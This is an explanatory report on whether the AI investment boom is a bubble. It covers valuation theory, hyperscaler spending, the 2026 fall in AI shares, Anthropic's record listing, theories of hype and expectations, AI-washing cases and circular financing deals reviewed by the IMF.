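# Hype and investment in artificial intelligence, compared with past technology bubbles

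## What is an AI bubble, and how did the boom get to where it stands?

The AI boom is the surge of investment in artificial intelligence that followed the release of ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, on 30 November 2022. Four years later, a handful of technology companies are spending more than $700 billion a year on buildings, chips and power equipment. The companies that sell AI models have large and growing revenues, but shares in many AI-related businesses have fallen sharply since mid-2026. Economists, central bankers and investors disagree about whether the boom is also a bubble. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because people use the word "bubble" to mean different things.

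### Price, value and the gap between them

Hype consists of claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and that people repeat because the claims attract attention or money. A speculative bubble is a period in which prices exceed what expected earnings can justify, and buyers pay them because they expect to resell at a higher price. The two often occur together, but exaggerated claims do not move prices if investors ignore them, and investors can bid up prices based on little more than the previous year's gains.

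To call a price too high, one needs something to measure it against. The usual yardstick is fundamental value, which is what an asset is worth today on the strength of the cash its owner can expect it to earn. "Today" matters here. A dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar now, so investors mark down future cash by the return they could get elsewhere, with something added for risk. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a survey of bubble theory applied to AI, start from a simple identity:

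P = F + B

P is the market price, F is the fundamental value, and B is the bubble component, the part of the price that expected cash cannot account for.

Suppose a share will pay its owner $4 next year, the payment will grow by 4% a year forever, and investors require an 8% return on an investment this risky. The standard formula divides the first payment by the required return minus the growth rate, so the fundamental value, F, is 4 / (0.08 − 0.04), or $100. If the share trades at $150, the bubble component, B, is $50.

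Paying that extra $50 can be rational. A buyer who knows the $50 is a bubble will still hold it if it offers the same expected 8% return as everything else, so it must have an expected value of $54 in a year. If the buyer sees a one-in-ten chance that the bubble vanishes during the year, the $50 has to grow to $60 if it survives (nine-tenths of 60 is 54). The more likely a crash is, the faster the price has to rise beforehand. Economists call this a rational bubble, and it can last as long as new buyers keep turning up. Other theories in Wang and Chen's survey rely on over-optimism and on the difficulty of betting against a share. Doing so usually means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. Because this is costly and can bring heavy losses even to someone who is right in the end, pessimists often stay out and optimists set the price.

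The identity is hard to apply because only P can be observed directly. If payments on the same $150 share grow by 5.33% a year instead of 4%, F is 4 / 0.0267, or $150, and there is no bubble. The bubble therefore depends entirely on a difference of 1.33 percentage points in long-run growth, which nobody can settle in advance from a company's accounts. Wang and Chen connect this with the economist Eugene Fama's argument that any test of whether a price is right also tests the model used to calculate the "right" price. An AI share that looks expensive may be overpriced, or the analyst's model may leave out growth or misjudge risk. Hindsight is of limited help, because earnings can disappoint through bad luck even when the valuation was reasonable.

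Fundamental value also depends on interest rates. If the required return in the example rises from 8% to 9% and growth stays at 4%, F drops from $100 to $80, even though forecasts of cash haven't changed. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, a base for most other required returns, was 5.08% on 2 December 2026 according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026), and traders were almost certain that official rates would rise again the following week. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that AI investment increases the demand for capital and may itself be helping to push up real interest rates, which would lower the fundamental value of the companies making the investment.

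None of this depends on whether the technology works. Internet search, online shopping and cloud computing all became central to the economy, but Wang and Chen point out that investors in the late 1990s still paid far more for many internet companies than those companies' eventual cash flows could support. F includes only the cash that reaches the owner of a share. A useful product can make its customers rich while competition holds down its makers' profits. Even a share in a very profitable company can be a poor purchase at $150 if it is worth $100.

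As of May 2026, Wang and Chen judged AI to be a real technological revolution with bubbles in some of its parts. They saw the best support for prices among the large listed suppliers of equipment, which have revenue and high margins, and the weakest among some privately held AI developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They made this judgment before the falls in share prices described below, but their method of assessing each part of the industry separately is still useful, because the companies in the chain earn their money in different ways and at different times.

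### Who pays whom

Revenue enters the chain when people subscribe to a chatbot or businesses pay for AI by the amount they use. This money goes to AI developers, the companies that train and sell models, of which OpenAI and Anthropic are the best known. Developers need enormous amounts of computing power and rent much of it from hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large data centres, and from smaller specialists such as CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN. Meta is also a hyperscaler, but it builds mostly for its own services. These data centre companies pay construction firms, power suppliers, server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, and chip makers. Nvidia, the leading supplier of the processors, took in $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, which ended in April 2026. Of that, $75.2 billion came from data centres.

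The roles overlap. Google and Amazon develop models as well as renting out computers, and a customer may buy AI from a hyperscaler without dealing with a developer. Besides customers' payments, hyperscalers draw on profits from older businesses such as advertising and online retail, and they have begun to borrow heavily. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that their AI-related bond issues will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, around 8% of all bonds sold that year by companies with sound credit ratings. Some suppliers also invest in or lend to customers who commit to buying from them, which is known as circular financing.

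A company's place in this chain affects how much its sales show. Nvidia is paid soon after it ships a chip, but the buyer has to earn the money back over several years from developers, who have to earn it from their customers. Nvidia's sales are capital expenditure for the hyperscalers that buy its chips, so they are excellent evidence that hyperscalers are spending, but only indirect evidence that end customers will pay enough to justify that spending.

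### Four years of building

Nvidia's shares were among the first to rise in response to ChatGPT, and the company's market value passed $1 trillion in mid-2023. Construction took longer to speed up. The clearest measure of it is capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of company reports, puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before. That quarter's spending also equalled 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024, which implies a total of about $250 billion for that year.

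The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, tracks the sector because of its demand for electricity. Its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts five companies' capital expenditure at more than $400 billion that year. The agency expects that to rise by a further 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion. Fitzgerald's figures show that by October four of the companies had told investors to expect a combined $720–740 billion, somewhat ahead of the IEA's forecast.

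| Capital expenditure planned for 2026, in $ billion | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's cut of $5 billion in October did not come from any loss of appetite. Outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

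Some published totals are larger, mostly because they count more kinds of spending. A July estimate by the data company FactSet, cited in EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026), comes to nearly $800 billion because it adds finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases) and customer prepayments. Goldman Sachs projects about $765 billion of AI-related capital expenditure in 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion in 2031. Some estimates of all spending on AI exceed $1 trillion. But company totals also include spending that has little to do with AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses. Growth rates are meaningful only if the same definition is used throughout. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) also reports that spending on the four-company count has nearly tripled in two years. Comparing the narrow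 figure for 2024 with the widest one for 2026 would make it seem to have quadrupled.

### The fall in AI shares since June 2026

Chip shares slipped on 4 June after a historic rally, with Broadcom and the memory maker Micron among the losers (Capelouto, 2026, *Chip stocks fall after extended rally*). On 23 June, chip shares plunged worldwide (ABC News, 2026, *Tech stocks are plummeting. Is AI to blame?*). At the start of July, the main index of American chip shares lost 12% in two sessions. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies reached a record in the same week, and Constantin (2026), in *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*, describes investors moving from chips into software, so at that stage money was moving within the market more than leaving it.

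By October, chip makers' shares were falling despite record profits, as CNA's *Why are AI stocks tumbling when demand is still booming?* (2026) described. A share price depends on profits for decades ahead, so it can fall in a record quarter if investors start to expect slightly less growth afterwards or require a higher return.

The big technology companies reported quarterly results in the last week of October. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found both strong demand for AI and "monstrous" spending on it. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, fell 13%, their worst day ever, after growth in search advertising slowed, partly because of queries in Google's own "AI mode". Amazon reported plunging free cash flow, the cash left over after capital expenditure. Intel's shares fell 29% the next day after it forecast a long slump in sales of personal computers,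 because the AI boom had made their memory chips expensive. Lang and Uberti (2026), in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*, treat all of this as pressure on the AI trade, which fairly describes the market. But Alphabet's and Intel's troubles arose because the spread of AI was hurting older businesses, so the falls in their shares are weak evidence that investors had overestimated demand for AI.

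In the first week of November, after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). The Nasdaq Composite, which leans towards technology, lost 5.52%, its biggest drop in 19 months. That put it in a correction, a fall of more than 10% from a recent high. Nvidia lost 9.26%, and AMD and Micron each lost more than 17% (Radar Digital, *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff*, 2026).

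### Two record listings

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, entered this market as the first large company of its kind to sell shares to the public. It listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November at $83 a share and raised $93.5 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had set the previous record of $85.7 billion five months earlier. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, and closed 17% above the issue price. They fell by about a tenth the next day. Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reported that they were trading below $83 on 24 November.

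Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) put Anthropic's value on 20 November at about $1.6 trillion, counting shares that it has promised but not yet issued. That was about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, which implies sales of about $40 billion. If sales grew fivefold to $200 billion and a quarter of that became profit, $1.6 trillion would be 32 times annual earnings, which is high but familiar for a successful technology company. If sales only doubled, at the same margin, it would be 80 times. Kaush Amin, an investment manager at US Bank, told Reuters that the price "assumes years of rapid growth". The arithmetic supports him, but it doesn't show whether the assumption is reasonable.

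The fall in Anthropic's shares below their issue price is inconclusive. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, notes that SpaceX shares fell below theirs in about a month and Facebook shares did so on their second trading day in 2012. Facebook later became Meta, one of the four companies in the table above. One analyst called Anthropic's fall "the real price discovery", while three brokers began their coverage with favourable ratings and price targets of up to $150.

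The recovery that followed is also hard to interpret. Anthropic gained 15.86% on 30 November and closed at $106.45, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). It rose again on each of the next two days, and TMTPost's *美股收评：道指日线七连涨，Anthropic再创收盘新高，英伟达跌3%* reported another record close on 2 December. Judging by the sum raised and its market value, the company had sold only about 8% of its shares. The index company MSCI had scheduled Anthropic to join its global indexes at the close of 30 November. Funds that track an index must buy the shares in it at any price, and one research firm expects them to buy up to 30% of the Anthropic shares on offer by the end of the year. Forced buying of a small supply of shares may explain part of the rise, but it has no bearing on what the company will earn.

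### From the November low to December

The wider market fell steeply again on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's debut. The S&P 500 lost 3.7%, its seventh daily loss in a row, and joined the Dow in a correction. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.28%, erasing its gains for 2026, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). Nvidia closed its worst week since 2008. On Monday 23 November it reinstated Jensen Huang, the chief executive whose departure had unsettled investors, and its shares rose by nearly 30% in a day. Such a large change in the price of the sector's central company after one appointment is a reason to doubt that the November lows were the market's considered estimate of what AI is worth.

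November's losses were modest outside chip stocks. The Nasdaq Composite fell 3.77% over the month and the S&P 500 fell 3.11%, while the chip index fell 11.7%, according to TMTPost's *美股收评：三大指数集体收涨，Anthropic涨近16%*. AI shares were still climbing on 1 December, when the Nasdaq gained another 1.31%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

The rally did not last the week. On Friday 4 December the Nasdaq fell 2.36% and the S&P 500 fell 1.47%, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Two pieces of news were behind the drop. Nvidia announced that it could not file its quarterly report on time because of a board investigation of Huang and a former executive and weaknesses in its internal controls. Its shares fell 7.8%, as Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang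 probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026) reported. This was a management problem of a kind that could affect a company in any industry. The other news, which bears directly on fundamental value, was a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was falling behind its own revenue targets for the fourth quarter. Shares in the cloud company Oracle dropped to their lowest price in more than three years, and CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell too. All four businesses depend on AI developers' ability to keep paying for computing. OpenAI's targets are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is missing a cautious forecast or a very ambitious one.

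## How do promises about a technology attract money?

Fundamental value depends on cash that nobody has earned yet, so anyone raising money for a new technology has to persuade other people about the future. In the earlier example, a small change in assumed growth was enough to make the $150 share look fairly priced, and investors have to decide whose predictions to believe. Sociologists have spent three decades studying how such predictions come to direct research budgets and investment. Financial economists have measured a few cases in which little more than a change of wording moved a share price.

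### From promise to obligation

Researchers in the sociology of expectations treat promises and forecasts as part of how people build technologies. The field's central idea comes from *Promising technology* (1993), in which the Dutch researcher Harro van Lente argued that promises turn into requirements.

Suppose some chemists say that a new membrane could clean industrial waste water cheaply. The claim is vague and easy to make. If it interests a ministry, officials may set aside a budget, and they then have to set a target, such as a volume of water filtered at a given cost by a given year. The chemists now have to deliver what they had offered only as a possibility. Rival laboratories see the budget and start their own programmes for fear of being left behind, and each new programme makes the field look more credible to everyone else.

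Van Lente and his colleague Arie Rip saw much of this when they studied membrane technology in the 1990s. People in the field kept asking what Shell was planning and what Japan was funding. One interviewee reasoned that membranes must be important because someone from a university was writing their history.

Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, generalised from cases like this to argue that shared expectations attract allies and bind them to one another through mutual obligations. A sceptic has trouble countering these expectations early on because, as van Lente (2012) pointed out in *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, the only reliable way to check a technological promise is to try to fulfil it, which costs money. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, considered promises especially important before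 a product reaches the market, when there are no sales to judge it by.

Funders eventually ask for results. According to Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, the results can fall far short of the original promise as long as they are convincing enough to win another round of money. He also describes fields that keep receiving money without producing the breakthroughs, as though they could postpone them indefinitely. A missed target may mean that the idea was bad or that the effort was too small, and people who have already committed themselves have good reason to prefer the second explanation, which calls for more money. Stopping while a competitor is still spending also looks like giving up.

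This last step is the least dependable part of the theory. In Audétat's own account of gene therapy, investors and funders abruptly lost enthusiasm in 2000 when results disappointed, and he thinks such retreats are probably much more common than successes. The theory explains old cases better than it predicts new ones, because it allows failure to end funding in some cases and prolong it in others.

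Vague promises about a technology can impress policymakers but put off the companies that would have to build it. In *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, Rip and Voß (2013) describe how broad labels such as "nanotechnology" help to raise money for new fields. But in *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, Parandian and colleagues (2012) found companies holding back from nanotechnology in electronics and drug delivery, each waiting for others to move, because the promises were so open-ended that nobody could say what customers would eventually want.

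Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. Many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to secure funds, even though they worried that hype would lead people to expect more than they could deliver. These admissions are fairly credible because they go against the specialists' own interests, but they don't show how much extra money the exaggeration brought in.

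The way a country pays for science also seems to affect how grand the promises are. Audétat recounts Ulrike Felt's comparison of four countries after an IBM laboratory in Zurich made a breakthrough in 1986 in superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Although the discovery was made in Switzerland, the American press carried the grandest stories about future applications. American universities needed public support for their budgets, while scientists in Switzerland, Germany and Austria saw little need to address a wider public.

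### When a forecast helps to come true

Moore's law is the standard example of an expectation that helped to fulfil itself. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, used five data points to forecast that the number of components on the cheapest-to-make kind of chip would double every year for a decade, a 1,024-fold increase, to 65,000. The forecast held up well, but in 1975 he slowed it to a doubling every two years, or 32-fold over a decade.

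Mollick (2006) argues in *Establishing Moore's Law* that the "law" was a succession of different forecasts, and that it looked so accurate partly because people kept revising it. Moore's 1975 chart had a gap from 1965 to 1968 because he plotted only chips close to the limit of what factories could make, and few products in those years came near it. When his business partner Robert Noyce reprinted the chart for a wider readership in 1977, he left out that qualification, and readers saw almost 20 years of unbroken growth.

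By Moore's own account, nobody was planning a business around his forecast in 1975. Companies later did, and *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) explains why Intel wanted them to. Intel could not keep shrinking its circuits unless other firms developed new materials and machines, so Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and international roadmaps to fix the pace. Once enough companies were working towards the same date, it made sense to plan for it, because a supplier whose machine was ready two years early would have had few customers, and one that was two years late would have lost them to a rival.

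Chip density grew at a regular pace. Mollick calculates that the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. The Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* notes that chips with 30 billion transistors still matched the 1975 forecast in 2017.

Belief alone could not have made Moore's law come true. Buyers wanted almost every memory chip that the industry could make, and companies that fell behind lost out to foreign competitors. Belief also could not overcome physical limits. Moore based his 1975 revision partly on a new type of memory chip that insiders expected to be on sale within a few years, but the chip proved too sensitive to natural background radiation. Shared expectations sometimes led firms to invest in the wrong technology. The industry expected the usual method of printing circuits to become obsolete by the mid-1980s, so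 some firms developed expensive replacements, but the method is still in use. MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* treats Moore's law as an exception among innovators' forecasts, which makes it a poor guide to whether the next forecast will come true.

### Imagined futures and contagious stories

Investors in a technology without precedent can't calculate their odds as a roulette player can, because the outcome depends on inventions that nobody has made and on what competitors will do. In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the German sociologist Jens Beckert argues that people in this position act as if one particular future were going to happen. He calls their beliefs about that future "fictional expectations", though he doesn't mean that they are false. A business plan resembles a novel in that it describes a world that does not exist, in enough detail for readers to imagine themselves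 in it. Forecasts and valuation models make that world more credible by putting numbers on it. In the share example, the imagined future affects the price through the growth rate.

Beckert thinks capitalism needs such expectations, since few people would otherwise finance research or lend for decades. Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert (2026) are more critical in *What fiction does within and outside technoscience*. They focus on claims that are not yet facts but guide investment as if they were. Their example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Beckert's concept explains why investors need a story, but it can't separate the claims that deserve money from hype, because a cautious sales forecast is as fictional in his sense as a wild one.

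The American economist Robert Shiller is more interested in how stories spread. In *Narrative Economics*, a 2017 lecture that he expanded into a book in 2019, he borrows a model of epidemics from the 1920s. It divides the population into people who have yet to catch the story (S), people who are spreading it (I) and people who have lost interest, each as a share of the whole. The share of spreaders changes at the rate

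dI/dt = cSI − rI

where c measures how contagious the story is and r is the rate at which spreaders lose interest. Suppose that c is 0.6 a week and r is 0.2. At first almost everyone is new to the story, S is close to 1, and the number of spreaders grows at a rate of about 40% a week. By the time only a third of the population is still new to it, cS has fallen to 0.2, new recruits merely replace the people dropping out, and the story has reached its peak. From then on it fades, even if nobody has refuted it.

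If investors' enthusiasm behaves like this, share prices can start to fall without any bad news about the business. The October 2026 fall in chip makers' shares would fit, but it also has more ordinary explanations, and the model offers no way to choose between them. Nobody can measure c and r in advance. Researchers usually count how often a phrase appears in newspapers or books, but talk about shares is a result of rising prices as well as a cause. Shiller acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to separate here.

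### The hype cycle

The most widely used picture of rising and falling enthusiasm for a technology is the hype cycle, a commercial product that the American research and consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. The chart plots expectations against time. After a breakthrough or a product launch, the line climbs steeply to a "peak of inflated expectations" and then, as results disappoint, drops into a "trough of disillusionment". As users gradually learn what the technology is good for, the line rises more gently to a plateau of routine use. Gartner's analysts place technologies along this curve every year, and many managers consult it when deciding what to buy and when.

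The curve combines a short burst of attention with the slow spread of a useful product. Both are familiar, but that doesn't mean most technologies go through them in this order. *The Economist* examined the record in August 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole curve, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. Investors who hold on because the curve turns up again are therefore relying on its least reliable part.

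It is also unclear what the curve measures. Galanos objects that AI is a collection of applications, many of which kept developing through the "AI winters" of the mid-1970s and early 1990s, when funders had lost faith in the field. He sees hype as moving from one social group to another, so specialists may be tired of an idea just as ministers discover it. Similarly, Gartner had generative AI, which produces text and images, sliding into the trough in 2025, but hyperscalers kept raising their capital expenditure. The disappointment of managers trying out chatbots was evidently a poor guide to investment in data centres.

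Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, study Gartner as a "promissory organisation", a firm that produces and sells knowledge about the future. Its clients include companies that sell new technologies and companies deciding whether to buy them. If enough buyers postpone a purchase because Gartner's chart shows a technology heading for the trough, the technology's sales will disappoint and the forecast will appear correct. Moore's law similarly helped to bring about what it predicted, though companies also used engineers and factories to meet that forecast.

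### What a new name was worth

None of this shows whether investors respond to the words or to the technology behind them. The ideal test would be a company that changed only its name, and some companies in the late 1990s came close. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) examined 95 companies that took internet-style names, typically by adding ".com", between June 1998 and July 1999. It used an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return expected over the same days. The difference is called the abnormal return.

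Abnormal returns totalled about 74% over the ten days surrounding the announcement. The gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet, and the researchers found no sign that it reversed afterwards.

*The impact of name changes on company value* (Mase, 2009) notes that earlier American research had found little effect from name changes, except among this small group of dotcom companies. The fashion for the internet evidently made the difference. Rau's *Name Changes* describes investors in hot markets buying companies with even a vague connection to the favoured industry. In a sequel published in 2005, Rau, Cooper and other colleagues looked at companies that dropped their internet names after the crash and found abnormal returns of about 64% over 60 days. Investors had bid up companies for adding an internet name and later for dropping one, which is hard to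 reconcile with any steady view of what the internet was worth to these businesses.

The pattern continued after the dotcom era. The Eccles School, the Utah business school where Cooper teaches, cites companies that added words such as "crypto" to their names. In December 2017, a struggling drinks maker called Long Island Iced Tea renamed itself Long Blockchain, and its shares nearly tripled in a day.

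There are reasons to treat the 74% with caution. Managers choose when to rename a company, and some do so when they have other good news. Investors also reacted more strongly when real strategic changes accompanied a ".com" name, so they cared somewhat about substance. Many of the companies were tiny and thinly traded, so a few eager buyers could push up the share price. All the announcements came before the market peaked in March 2000, so the lack of an early reversal is no evidence that the gains survived the crash.

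### Does saying "AI" have the same effect?

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, at least one company's shares jumped much as others had after the dotcom renamings. In January 2023 shares in BuzzFeed, an online publisher, more than doubled in a day on news that it would use OpenAI's technology to help make quizzes. Within months they had fallen below their price before the news.

But investors were also responding to differences between businesses. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), the economists Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang estimated how much of each American listed company's work generative AI could take over. Shares in the more exposed companies outperformed those in the less exposed by about 0.4% a day in the period after ChatGPT's release. The economists based their estimates on the jobs that companies' employees did, so investors can't simply have been rewarding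 companies for talking about AI. The result does show that investors were paying for savings that almost no company had yet made.

Counting mentions of AI is a much weaker test. The data company FactSet found that 306 companies in the S&P 500 index, about six in ten, mentioned AI on their earnings calls for the third quarter of 2025, so a mention no longer sets a company apart. The companies that talk about AI most are often technology companies with fast-growing sales, and that growth could easily explain any higher returns. To match the name-change study, a test would need companies that started talking about AI while nothing else about them changed.

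### AI washing

Regulators have acted against some companies for "AI washing", which means making false or exaggerated claims about the use of AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. According to the SEC, Delphia had falsely claimed to use clients' data in machine-learning models to choose investments. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings. In January 2025 the SEC reached a settlement with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold an AI system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found that most of the orders had needed human help.

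The case of Nate, a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases, involved more money. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million from investors while contract workers, many of them in the Philippines, filled in the orders by hand, and that the app's actual automation rate was effectively zero. If the allegations are true, professional investors paid for a technology that barely existed. Cases like this show that false claims can raise money, but not how often they do, because regulators find only some offenders and pursue the cases they expect to win.

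Neither the 74% nor these frauds can be applied directly to Microsoft or Nvidia. Large listed companies publish audited accounts, which hundreds of analysts examine. Alphabet's record fall in October, for instance, followed a figure in its accounts. When a company already earns large profits, investors have more than promises to go on. A 74% gain on Anthropic's value in late November 2026 would have been about $1.2 trillion, far more than anyone could plausibly attribute to a word.

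A company's size is less of a safeguard when it is privately held. Theranos, an American company that claimed it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood, was valued at about $9 billion before its technology was exposed as unreliable and courts convicted its managers of fraud. Audétat cites it as an example of Silicon Valley's habit of "fake it till you make it". The comparison does not extend to OpenAI's technology, since OpenAI has a widely used product and large revenue. But OpenAI does not publish accounts as a listed company must, so outsiders have to take more on trust.

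Large companies' most valuable claims are forecasts, which are much harder to police than statements about what a product does today. Since 1995, American law has given listed companies considerable protection from investors' lawsuits over forecasts that carry adequate warnings. A chief executive who sincerely predicts that AI will transform medicine by 2030 may attract billions of dollars and be wrong without having committed fraud.

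## Who gains from large claims about AI, and how is the building paid for?

Founders, investors, suppliers and bankers can all profit from large claims about AI, but they do so in different ways and have very different amounts to lose. They may sincerely believe the claims, and many are paid long before anyone knows whether the claims were right. The more companies borrow to build data centres, the more pension funds, insurers and other lenders stand to lose.

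### What each party earns, and when

| | Source of income | When the money arrives | Who loses if the claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Shares in their own company | When they sell, at a stock-market listing or privately | Later investors, staff who hold shares, and founders who haven't sold |
| Venture funds | A yearly fee and a share of profits | The fee every year, the profits when the fund sells its stakes | Mostly the pension funds and endowments that supplied the money |
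| Chip suppliers | Sales of chips | Soon after delivery | Customers first, then the supplier as orders dry up |
| Hyperscaler executives | Salary and awards of shares | Over several years | Shareholders, including the executives, and then lenders |
| Banks | Fees for selling shares and bonds, and interest on loans | Fees at the sale, interest over years | Buyers of the shares and bonds, and banks on loans they keep |
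| Consultancies | Fees for advice | During or soon after a project | The clients |

Venture funds, which invest other people's money in young companies, commonly charge about 2% of the fund each year and keep a fifth of any profit. On a $1 billion fund, the managers collect $20 million a year, or up to $200 million over ten years, even if every investment fails. If the investments double in value, the managers earn roughly another $200 million.

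Fund managers usually start raising their next fund before they have sold much of the last one's investments, so they have to show investors valuations instead of cash. Suppose someone pays $1 billion for 1% of an AI developer. Earlier investors can now value the company at $100 billion and mark up their stakes, although only $1 billion has changed hands. A fund manager therefore benefits from optimism about AI well before the developer earns a profit.

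Founders' wealth rises and falls with the same valuations. They usually can't sell most of their shares until the company lists, so a founder who exaggerates normally shares in the loss. Private share sales weaken that link by letting founders and staff turn a high valuation into cash early. Executives at hyperscalers could also lose money, since much of their pay comes in shares. But in the short run, heavy spending reduces their companies' reported profit less than their cash, because a company pays for a data centre as it builds it but spreads the cost over many years when it calculates profit.

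Banks and consultancies have less at stake. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue $305 billion of bonds in 2026. If banks charged 0.5% to sell them, they would earn about $1.5 billion straight away, while many of the buyers would wait more than ten years to get their money back. Consultancies advise companies on how to adopt AI, so their published forecasts of its benefits also advertise their services.

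A person's incentive to make a claim is a good reason to check it, but it can't show that the claim is false. A founder has just as much reason to promote a real breakthrough as a false one. Sceptics can profit too, by betting against shares or selling newsletters that predict a crash.

### How circular financing works

A chip supplier normally takes little risk on what its customers do with the chips. In circular financing, the supplier also invests in the customer, so it takes on more of that risk.

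Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on that maker's chips. The maker has a gross margin of 75%, so the chips cost $2.5 billion to make. Because the $10 billion comes back as revenue, the maker has spent only $2.5 billion overall. But it owns a stake that it bought for $10 billion, and its accounts show $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of gross profit.

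This is not necessarily improper. The developer receives real chips, and it may have had no other way to pay for them. Car makers routinely lend to people who buy their cars. A chip maker may also judge an AI developer better than a bank would, because it sees orders from the whole industry.

The $2.5 billion figure is right only if the maker had no other buyer for the chips. If other customers were waiting with cash, the stake cost the maker $10 billion in lost sales. Deals of this kind are therefore cheapest for a supplier when demand is weak, which is also when they are most likely to mislead investors. Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns* describes chip and memory makers as having sold most of their output years ahead, so they are less likely to be using such deals to clear unwanted stock. But some of those orders come from companies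 that depend on the same financing, so a full order book is not independent proof of demand.

Whether the deal is sound depends on how much the developer's customers pay. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chipmaker's stake entitles it to everything the chips earn after running costs. If that comes to $3 billion a year for five years, the chipmaker receives $15 billion and has helped a good customer start sooner. The developer can also show other investors a business worth funding.

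If customers pay enough to leave only $1 billion a year, the stake brings in $5 billion. The maker has to write down an investment that it recorded at $10 billion, and the developer can't afford another order unless someone puts in more money. The maker still comes out ahead on the deal, because it spent $2.5 billion to get $5 billion. Its shareholders may do much worse. If they had treated the $7.5 billion of gross profit as permanent and valued it at 20 times a year's earnings, they would have added $150 billion to the maker's market value, before tax and overheads, and would lose all of it if the repeat orders stopped. Telecoms suppliers had a similar problem when they lent to their customers in the late 1990s.

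### The IMF's review of 14 deals

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 publicly disclosed deals of this kind, all made since 2023, for its October 2026 report on financial stability. The deals exchanged about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments, according to Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that hyperscalers led the investors. The investors put the equity into financially weaker AI firms, which promised to buy services or chips.

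In the worked example, the supplier's own money paid for every chip, but in the IMF's figures, the equity covers only about a fifth of the promised purchases. The firms that received the investment owe about $320 billion of the debt, which brings their funding to $620 billion, or 44% of what they have promised to spend. Even if all $650 billion of debt went towards those purchases, another $450 billion would have to come from customers or new investors. The firms also have other bills to pay and debts to repay. The money is less circular than the name implies, but the suppliers are counting on a lot of revenue that nobody has yet provided.

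A handful of firms account for most of the financing and promises, so the 14 deals spread the risk less than their number suggests. Ren and Reinicke (2026) reported in *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?* that by January 2026, OpenAI alone had committed to spend more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure and had not yet made a profit.

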